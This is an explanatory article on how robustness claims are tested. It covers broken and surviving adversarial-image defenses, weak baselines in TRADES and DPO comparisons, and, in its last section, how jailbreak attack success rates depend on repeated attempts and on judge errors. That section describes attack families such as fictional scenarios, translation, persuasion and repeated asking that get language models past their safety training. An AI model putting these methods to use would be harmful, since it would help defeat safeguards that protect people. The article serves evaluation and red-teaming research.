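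Researchers have since begun to check the attacks too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a framework that runs many attacks on the same models under the same limits and scores each by how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack derived differently gave almost the same figures as AutoAttack on leading RobustBench models. That agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on gradients and could miss the same weaknesses.

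### What survived

Adversarial training has held up under retesting. Its measured accuracy under attack has fallen only a little, with AutoAttack lowering the figure for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from a reported 47.04 percent to 44.04 percent. Nobody has found an attack that brings a well-trained model of this kind close to zero within the stated limit. This is partly because the method adds nothing to the finished classifier that could block a gradient. The developer trains an ordinary network on the most damaging images PGD can find, so the training suffers if PGD finds weak ones. Athalye and colleagues also noted that the original evaluation had already checked for all five warning signs.

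The claim survived retesting partly because it was modest, and it held only within its threat model. Training against small ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection against other kinds of change, and 44 percent accuracy would be useless in most settings with a real attacker.

Certified defenses, by contrast, survived because they come with a mathematical proof for each image. One method calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that any permitted change could produce, and checks that the correct label always keeps the highest score. Another, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, takes the most common label, and uses the label counts to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability.

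Croce and Hein tested a certified model whose developers had proved that it would classify at least 93.32 percent of test digits correctly under any attack within the limit. The developers had also reported 96.38 percent accuracy against the attacks they tried. AutoAttack lowered that figure to 93.96 percent, still above the proved minimum, so the model's true robust accuracy must lie between 93.32 and 93.96 percent. An uncertified defense has only the upper figure, which a better attack can always lower.

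A proof of robustness covers only the norm and radius the developer chose, so it does not apply to a slightly larger change or a rotated image. According to Croce and Hein, certified models in 2020 were also not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. Developers could therefore choose a modest guarantee or a higher score that might later turn out to be wrong.

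### A defense that was broken twice

Researchers still propose defenses that they say are robust without adversarial training or a proof. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, attracted particular interest. Its classifier processes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, makes a prediction from many of its internal layers, and combines the predictions with a voting rule that limits the influence of a few overconfident layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of object. Those scores were close to the best in the field, and the classifier took much less computation to train.

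They had two good reasons for confidence. The defense did well against AutoAttack. Also, when they let an attack alter a blank image without limit until the classifier labeled it, say, a cat, the result looked somewhat like a cat. Robust models often behave this way, so this suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

In November 2024 a team that included Carlini and Tramèr announced that an adaptive attack had reduced the defense's accuracy almost to zero. Fort then found an error in the attack code that invalidated the result. The attack ran in rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the changes could build up over 20 rounds to 160/255, enough to hide the picture in noise.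 The critics quickly acknowledged the mistake.

The first team then corrected its attack and joined a second team that had been retesting the same defense. The corrected attack, reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), stayed within the limit. The table shows the defense's accuracy as the first team strengthened its attack.

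| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, designed on a copy of the model without the voting rule | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-100 came from running PGD for longer. Leaving the voting rule out while designing the attack also made a big difference, which shows that the rule had been hiding the gradient. Every method in the table was several years old.

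Zhang and colleagues also checked the original evaluation by modifying the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the inventors' attack on it. The attack found one for only 60 percent of images, so it had been too weak to support the original claim. An inventor could run this check before publication without knowing how to break the defense.

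The corrected figures come from only 100 test images, so the true CIFAR-100 figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 percent. Even 22 percent is well below the original 48 percent. Fort's preliminary figure of over 20 percent on CIFAR-100 may also be right, because it came from a stronger version of the model. The defense has some robustness, but far less than the original paper reported. To avoid repeating their error, the critics now save the attacked images and use a separate program to check them against the limit.

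### The current leaders

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 category of the RobustBench leaderboard, none newer than 2024. The most robust was 75.28 percent accurate under AutoAttack and 93.6 percent accurate on ordinary photographs, where the best classifier without a defense reached 99.5 percent. Across the category, robust models were on average about 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary photographs than undefended models of the same or similar design.

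The leading models still depend on adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74 percent accuracy for a large network trained this way with 300 million artificial images, 30 points above Mądry and colleagues' model under the same set of attacks. Adversarial training has also held up under years of adaptive attacks, so this improvement claim is about as secure as any in the field, though much of the gain comes from larger networks and more data.

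First place is less certain. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took an adversarially trained model that scored 73.71 percent and added a step that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This raised the score to 75.28 percent, or 157 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. The step is meant to remove small variations that carry little information about the picture but give an attacker something to exploit. It also passes no gradient for values near the average, which Amini and colleagues give as a reason for adding it only after training. Part of the gain could therefore come from a hidden gradient. Square Attack offers some protection against this, but a more direct test would be to design attacks on the model without the added step and try them on the full model, as Zhang and colleagues did with the voting rule. *Sensitivity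 as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the Bartoldson model first instead, possibly from an older copy of the leaderboard.

These scores may not be able to rise much further. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and estimated from the trend that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent, however much computing power developers used. They then showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that people would also score about 90 percent, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like the objects they were labeled as. Fort had noticed something similar at a lecture, where the audience mistook an altered picture of a house for a road, just as the classifier had. On images like these, the leaderboard counts an answer as wrong even when most people would give the same one.

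## When does an improvement come from a weak baseline?

Most of the failed defenses in the last section looked strong because their inventors had attacked them too weakly. A comparison can also mislead when the attack is strong but researchers trained the older method poorly. Suppose a new defense, A, scores 55 percent under attack and an older one, B, scores 47, but B would have scored 54 with better settings. A is as robust as its inventors say, but its lead over B should be 1 point instead of 8, which makes the case for switching to A much weaker.

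Researchers have disputed such claims about two widely used training methods, TRADES (a 2019 variant of adversarial training) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains language models on human preferences.

### The claim for TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images it misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change to the image can alter the label. The best-known TRADES model had a natural error of 15.1 percent and a boundary error of 28.3 percent, for a total robust error of 43.4 percent.

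Reducing one part can increase the other. In the team's toy example, the images are points on a line, and the correct label switches at every interval of ε. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point over a border, so its robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

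Plain adversarial training penalises wrong labels on attacked images. TRADES instead minimises

average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities that the model gives to each label. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary photographs. For the second term, the developer searches for the permitted change to a photograph that most alters those probabilities, then penalises the difference, whether or not the original answer was correct. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. When the team raised this weight from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5 to 50.6 percent and ordinary accuracy fell from 91.3 to 81.7 percent.

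TRADES, with a weight of 6 and a larger network, reached 56.61 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.04 percent for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. A gain of almost ten points was very large for this field, and the theory gave people a reason to credit the new loss. The method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which other entrants supplied the attacks.

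### When to stop training

Developers train a network in epochs, each one pass through the training images. At set points they lower the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. Ordinary classifiers rarely get worse with more training, so people usually train them for as long as they can.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training for too long can make a network less robust on test images. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy rose to 56.8 percent soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6 percent by the end of training, even though the network kept becoming more robust on its training images. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on four image datasets. When they continued training a published ImageNet model, its robust accuracy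 fell from 37.3 to 14.5 percent.

Plain adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, had therefore matched the 56.6 percent reported for TRADES. The two figures come from slightly different versions of the attack, but plain training scored higher than TRADES on both versions. It scored 57.7 percent to TRADES's 56.6 with the TRADES team's version, and 56.8 to 55.0 with Rice and colleagues' stronger version. Rice and colleagues describe the networks as identical, with 28 layers, although the TRADES paper gives 34. Deeper networks tend to be more robust, so that discrepancy probably didn't hurt TRADES.

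They also ran the public TRADES code past its usual stopping point, and it overfitted too.

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | At its best point | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, rerun from its public code | 55.9% | 49.4% |

The stopping point changes the result by 6.5 to 8.2 points, while the choice of method changes it by less than one point, and in opposite directions in the two columns.

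Using the test images to choose when to stop training is a mild form of cheating, since a developer wouldn't have them. Rice and colleagues checked how much this mattered by setting aside 1,000 training images and using those to choose instead. On a smaller network this gave 53.1 percent, compared with 53.3 percent with the test images. They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and only adding about 500,000 extra images beat early stopping by much.

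Most of TRADES's well-known ten-point gain over Mądry and colleagues' method came from early stopping, which the TRADES paper did not discuss. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that the released TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. The TRADES paper reports training for 100 epochs and attributes the gain to its loss function. Mądry and colleagues had trained for 200 epochs without stopping early. The omission need not have been meant to mislead, because robust overfitting was not yet well known in 2019.

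### Small settings with large effects

Pang and colleagues noticed that early stopping couldn't fully explain the improvement, because Rice and colleagues' version of plain adversarial training beat the original even without it. Part of the explanation was weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every step. Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES team had used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Across 21 papers on adversarial training, Pang and colleagues found three different values of weight decay, batches of 32 to 256 images, and training runs of 30 to 300 epochs.

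They then changed one setting at a time. With weight decay of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, plain adversarial training scored 46.4, 48.7 and 52.2 percent under AutoAttack. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 86 percent, so a developer who tuned weight decay on those photographs would have had no reason to think it mattered. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under PGD by 6.4 points, or by 1.1 points if the learning rate rose in proportion. Some other choices, such as raising the learning rate gradually at the start, made almost no difference.

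Weight decay matters for TRADES too. These are the AutoAttack scores for the same network with other settings held equal:

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | Lead for TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.2 points |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.6 points |

A researcher who compared well-tuned TRADES with the old baseline would find TRADES ahead by 5.1 points, while one who compared TRADES at its original weight decay with the well-tuned baseline would find plain adversarial training ahead by 1.3 points. All four scores are correct, and a paper could report either result and describe its procedure truthfully.

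### The advantage that TRADES kept

These matched figures suggest that Rice and colleagues slightly overstated their conclusion, and another team reached the same view. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used the same network, training schedule and stopping rule for every method, and chose the stopping point on separate images. They trained the plain baseline ten times, averaging 50.80 percent with a spread of 0.23. TRADES got 51.91 percent. They kept the better of two TRADES runs, which may have raised its score, but probably by only a tenth of a point or so. With 500,000 extra images, the baseline got 58.41 percent and TRADES got 59.45 percent.

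So TRADES was ahead by about one point, but it was about two points worse on ordinary photographs, and a small change to the baseline removed most of its lead. Gowal and colleagues trained the baseline against changes of up to 9.6/255 and tested it at 8/255 as before. It scored 51.81 percent under attack and still did better than TRADES on ordinary photographs. With the extra images, the same change closed only about a third of the gap.

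MART was meant to improve on TRADES, but in the same comparison it scored 51.93 percent, level with TRADES. With extra images, it scored slightly below plain adversarial training.

More recent comparisons are mixed. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested TRADES and plain adversarial training as baselines for their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour either. They averaged three runs on a small network. The table shows the lead of TRADES over plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, in percentage points, for each limit on the attacker.

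| Images | Limit on each pixel (ℓ∞) | Limit on the total change (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −0.5 | +1.4 |

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is more favourable to TRADES. It covers networks that were first trained for another purpose and then made robust. TRADES did better overall, and its lead grew with network size. For networks built on attention, the mechanism behind most language models, the two methods performed about equally.

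TRADES therefore still has an advantage, but it is smaller than originally claimed and doesn't appear in every setting. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, TRADES has a fairly reliable lead of one or two points, whereas its inventors reported almost ten. Elsewhere, whether it leads or trails depends on the images and the network. People still have good reasons to use it, including a setting that makes it easy to trade robustness against ordinary accuracy. Gowal and colleagues used it in their record-setting models, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used it for training.

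### Two ways to learn from preferences

The second dispute concerns how to train a language model on human judgments, which companies do partly to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. A person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. They usually assume that the probability of a person preferring reply y_w, the winner, to reply y_l, the loser, is

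P = σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the two replies score 2 and 1, a person should prefer the first about 73 percent of the time.

The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to increase

average of [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

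Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes reply y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability for a reference copy saved before this stage. The second term penalises the model for drifting from the copy. Without it, the model might drift towards odd replies that the reward model overrates.

DPO does without the separate reward model. Its starting point is that the best possible solution to the PPO problem has a known form, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

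r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + C

C depends on the prompt but not on the reply, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the formula for P gives a loss that needs only the language model, its reference copy and the recorded choices:

L_DPO = − average of log σ( β log[ π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ] − β log[ π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ] )

Before training, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the winning reply and halves that of the losing one, the loss falls to 0.63. Developers can reduce the loss with ordinary training tools, and the model doesn't have to write any replies during training.

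### DPO against a better PPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and reported that it did as well as PPO or better, while being much simpler. They tested it on making film reviews more positive, summarising Reddit posts, and holding a short dialogue. On the film reviews, DPO did better even than a version of PPO that used the true score instead of a learned one. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a reference summary about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. The dialogue test was weaker because it used a PPO model that other people had trained, and the team could not get that model to outperform the one it started from.

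Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, were puzzled that DPO did well on academic benchmarks while companies had built the most successful chatbots with PPO. They suspected that academics were running PPO badly. In their experiments, three changes improved PPO a lot: using large batches, rescaling the estimates of how much better than expected each reply was, and letting the reference copy slowly follow the model during training. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in every test, from dialogue to programming.

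They also argued that DPO has a flaw that doesn't depend on how well PPO is tuned. In one example, there are three possible replies. The reference copy writes the first two equally often and never writes the third, and the only human judgment is that the first is better than the second. The DPO loss depends only on how the first two compare, so it is as low as possible for any model that never writes the second. One such model writes the first reply 10 percent of the time and the third, which nobody has rated, 90 percent of the time. PPO cannot produce that model, because the penalty for writing something the copy would never write is infinite. The example shows what the loss permits, and real training may never produce such a model. In a small simulation, though, DPO did raise the probability of one unrated reply from 0.11 to 0.23.

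One of the paper's most striking results is poor evidence for comparing the two algorithms. A PPO-trained model solved 22.4 percent of a set of competition programming problems, compared with 16.4 percent for AlphaCode, an earlier system. The two systems started from different language models, so PPO may explain only part of the difference.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by Ivison and colleagues, is better controlled. They used the same starting model and preference data for both methods, cutting larger collections to 60,908 examples because PPO needs a lot of computing power. PPO scored higher than DPO on every collection. On average it was 2.9 points better at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. These differences are modest, and the same study found that better preference data could add up to 8 points in some areas. A team with a fixed budget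 might gain more by using DPO and spending the savings on data.

We can't tell from these results which difference between PPO and DPO matters, because there is more than one. PPO uses a reward model and learns from replies that the model being trained has just written, while standard DPO learns from a fixed collection. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but applies it to fresh replies. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared online DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, on mathematics and instruction following. The two performed similarly, and both did far better than DPO trained on a fixed collection. Fresh replies may therefore account for much of the improvement that people had credited to reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' earlier finding that DPO improved when the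 preference data more closely resembled the model's own output.

Comparisons between DPO and its many variants also depend on the training setup. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added DPO's usual preliminary training stage and a setting like β to two rivals that lacked both, and the rivals caught up with DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) concludes on theoretical grounds that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on how the reward model and the language model fall short of representing what people want. It would therefore be surprising if any of them won every fair comparison. The 2023 claim that DPO is simpler has held up well, but the claim that it performs at least as well holds mainly against PPO baselines that weren't carefully tuned.

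### The same problem outside safety

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that it can, for example, find other photographs of the same bird species. For four years, papers had reported great advances, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many of the newer methods had used better networks than the old ones, and that researchers had often chosen when to stop training by looking at test results. When Musgrave and colleagues retested old and new methods with the same network, the same automatic search for good settings, and repeated runs, the improvements were "marginal at best". These tests involved no attackers, so weak baselines can produce false progress even without the difficulties of adversarial testing.

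### How to build a fair baseline

The older method should get as many tuning attempts as the new one. Tuning helps partly by finding better settings and partly by luck. Gowal and colleagues' baseline varied by about 0.23 points from run to run. If a researcher tried 50 settings that made no real difference and kept the one with the best test score, that score would beat the average by about half a point, which is half of TRADES's lead in the same study.

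Researchers often copy a baseline's settings from its original paper, which also copies any mistakes in them. *AdaGAT* (2025) reports a gain of 1.36 points under AutoAttack over baselines trained this way. Pang and colleagues improved plain adversarial training by 3.5 points just by changing weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005, so a 1.36-point gain could come from the settings. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a faster form of adversarial training, gave the baselines the advantage. On several image datasets and networks, it reports the first, untuned run of its own method, while the baselines used already optimised settings where these existed. If a new method wins under those conditions, extra tuning is an unlikely explanation.

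Good settings also depend on the threat model. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) compares two kinds of black-box attack: transfer attacks, where the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model and hopes they also fool the target, and query-based attacks, where the attacker uses the target's own answers. Lowering the learning rate made models up to 64 percent more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query-based ones. A researcher who tunes a baseline for one kind of attack and tests it with the other unintentionally weakens it.

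A fair comparison gives both methods the same training data and the same starting model, as Ivison and colleagues did. Equal computing power is harder to arrange. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that TRADES runs each image through the network one extra time, so it uses more computing power than plain adversarial training for the same number of epochs. A paper can match either epochs or computing power, but it should report which.

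The stopping rule should also be the same for both, and it should use images from outside the test set. The attack used to choose the stopping point needs to be reliable. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Li and colleagues trained TRADES ten times on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting parameters. In seven of the ten runs, the model looked much more robust under PGD than under an attack that uses no gradients, which is a sign of a hidden gradient. One of these runs scored 28.7 percent under PGD and 10.4 percent under AutoAttack, while a normal run scored 24.4 and 20.3 percent. Choosing between these two runs by PGD score would have selected the one that was about half as robust. The problem depends on the settings, and it disappeared in ten further runs when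 Li and colleagues raised the weight 1/λ from 3 to 6, the value used for the original TRADES result.

One lucky or unlucky seed could therefore reverse a comparison, and readers can't tell whether it did if a paper reports only one run of each method. Three runs are enough to expose a problem this common, but too few to measure a half-point difference with any confidence.

Finally, researchers should add or remove one ingredient at a time. Gowal and colleagues did this with weight averaging, an old trick in which the final network uses a running average of its parameters from training. Adding it to plain adversarial training gained 1.4 points, slightly more than switching to TRADES did. If they had introduced a new loss and weight averaging together, readers would probably have credited the loss. The version without the ingredient is often the comparison readers most need, even when it looks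 too crude to be worth testing, as with the random baselines used to check interpretability methods.

Wang and Liu tested an extra loss term they had proposed by adding it to four existing methods. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on how much an attack could change each pixel, the term raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training under AutoAttack from 46.7 to 48.0 percent. It also helped two of the other methods but made TRADES slightly worse. They then compared their best system with 12 leading methods, taking many of those methods' scores from earlier papers, and beat the closest one by 0.3 points on a small network. The first comparison is much better evidence that the new term has an effect.

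## When can two attack success rates be compared?

A comparison between two techniques is unfair if their scores count different things, even if both techniques had the same tuning, data and starting model. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. The first requires that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and the second that they measure those quantities accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would break the first condition, even if the deaths were counted accurately.

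Much of the evidence comes from comparisons between attacks, but the same problems affect comparisons between defenses, since every attack success rate depends on the attack, the target and how successes are counted.

### One attempt or 392

Researchers usually count success per harmful request, not per attempt, and papers differ in how many attempts they allow at each request. Suppose a researcher picks a request at random from the population of interest and collects the replies R₁, R₂ and so on. Two common estimands are

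one attempt: S₁ = Pr( R₁ is harmful )

best of K attempts: S_K = Pr( at least one of R₁, …, R_K is harmful )

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1 percent, that chance is about 40 percent for 50 attempts and 98 percent for 392.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced generation exploitation, an attack that collects many replies to each request under different chatbot settings. They reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2, compared with 0.31 for an older attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the paper's description that the new attack got 392 replies per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG got only one. If each reply to a request had a 1 percent chance of success,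 the request would almost always count as a success for the new attack and a failure for GCG. The new attack may still be better, but these figures don't show it. A fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 intermediate versions of its attack worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the new attack on two sizes of Llama 2, taking 49 replies per request under each setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the replies more varied. Most of the gain came from combining varied replies with many attempts, whereas Huang and colleagues had credited particular settings with making the model more vulnerable.

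The best-of-K rate can change while the one-attempt rate stays the same because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose one defense always fails on a fifth of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 5 percent chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request. After one attempt per request, their attack success rates are 20 and 5 percent. After 50 attempts, they are 20 and 92 percent. Which defense is safer depends on how persistent the attackers are, and a paper that reports results for only one number of attempts can make either look safer.

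For the same reason, putting an average p into the formula above doesn't give the right best-of-K rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the requests' chances of success with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is approximately

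Γ(α + β) / ( Γ(β) · N^α )

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra attempts raise the success rate only slowly. With α at 0.5 and an average chance of 1 percent per attempt, 392 attempts at each request would succeed on about two-thirds of requests, compared with 98 percent if all requests were equally difficult.

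### Simply asking again

Repeating a request without any jailbreak is a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, but sent the unaltered requests only once. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the best jailbreak succeeded at a rate of 0.88 and the unaltered requests at 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each, the rate rose to 0.83. They also used a different judge and a setting that made replies unusually varied, so the remaining gap of 0.05 means little. But most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6, so they probably added little to the effect of asking repeatedly.

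Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect with ordinary settings. They tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. On Llama 2, none of the unaltered requests succeeded on a single attempt. With 100 attempts each, between 50 and 100 percent succeeded, depending on the judge. Based on an informal reading of the replies, the figure was about 42 percent. A defense can therefore look perfect in a one-attempt test and still fail on a large share of requests when users repeat them.

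The team also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on the model Vicuna. One attack puts the request in a fictional scenario, and the other rewrites it repeatedly. At first, the fiction attack got one reply per request and scored 32 percent, while the rewriting attack got up to 25 and scored 64 percent. When both got at most five replies, the fiction attack scored 66 percent and the rewriting attack 16 percent. A 50-point gap on 50 requests is unlikely to be chance, although the team ran each version only once. The cause is less certain, because the team also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which left it with fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts.

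### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose now that two tests allow the same number of attempts. The judge can still distort the comparison. Let a be the true success rate, meaning the share of replies that really are harmful. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Harmful replies then contribute TPR × a to the measured rate, and harmless ones contribute FPR × (1 − a). Adding them gives

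expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two equally safe systems, with *a* = 0.5 for both. The table shows error rates that would produce their result, for 1,000 replies from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged, out of 500 | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless replies flagged, out of 500 | 80 | 150 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
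| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

System B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that the judge is equally accurate on both. A researcher who knows the two error rates for each system can undo the distortion by rearranging the formula:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

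This gives 0.5 for both systems.

Judge errors matter most when a defense is strong. If only 1 percent of replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90 percent of harmful replies and 5 percent of harmless ones, the measured attack success rate is 5.9 percent and most of the recorded successes are false. A perfect defense would score 5 percent with that judge, so it would look barely better.

In practice, judges err differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook safe replies from Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for harmful ones, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, giving 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

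Nguyen and colleagues found still larger disagreements when they scored their eight attacks with three judges. The first counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The table gives average attack success rates across the three models for four of the attacks.

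| Attack family | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching, at 96 percent, and last under the stricter judge, at 2.7 percent. Persuasion rose from seventh to first. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that the team read, the model had only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The 96 percent figure is therefore clearly wrong. The 2.7 percent figure may be too low, because nobody has checked the stricter judge against careful human labels.

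Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already found that keyword matching could be worse than useless for ranking attacks. They paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks on a scale they converted to run from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The team's explanation is that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it stops refusing but gives poor answers. Their own judge therefore scores a reply as

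(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. It overrated replies by only 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. The judge from HarmBench, a rival set of tests, did about as well.

### False successes add up

Even a good judge can be unreliable when an attack makes many attempts, because one false alarm is enough for a request to count as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it would record a success for 39.5 percent of requests after 50 attempts each, even if every reply were harmless.

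*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked an automated judge against human labels. Its authors ran five attacks on four open models and had people rate 6,642 replies that the judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed about only 1,437 of them. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that may make thousands of attempts per request, appeared to be the most successful. It came last when the authors multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people considered harmful. This correction is crude because it can only lower a rate. Nobody labelled the replies that the judge had passed as safe, so any harmful ones among them went uncounted.

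*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and found them right little more than half the time. This seems to conflict with Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, which compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. On one set, Mu measured an accuracy of 88.3 percent for the HarmBench judge, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports figures as low as 45 percent for the same judge. The samples probably explain most of the difference. Mu's set included ordinary refusals, which are easy to recognise, whereas one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the other study as harmful. The harder sample is more relevant to an attack with many attempts, because the attack counts as a success if the judge flags any one of the replies.

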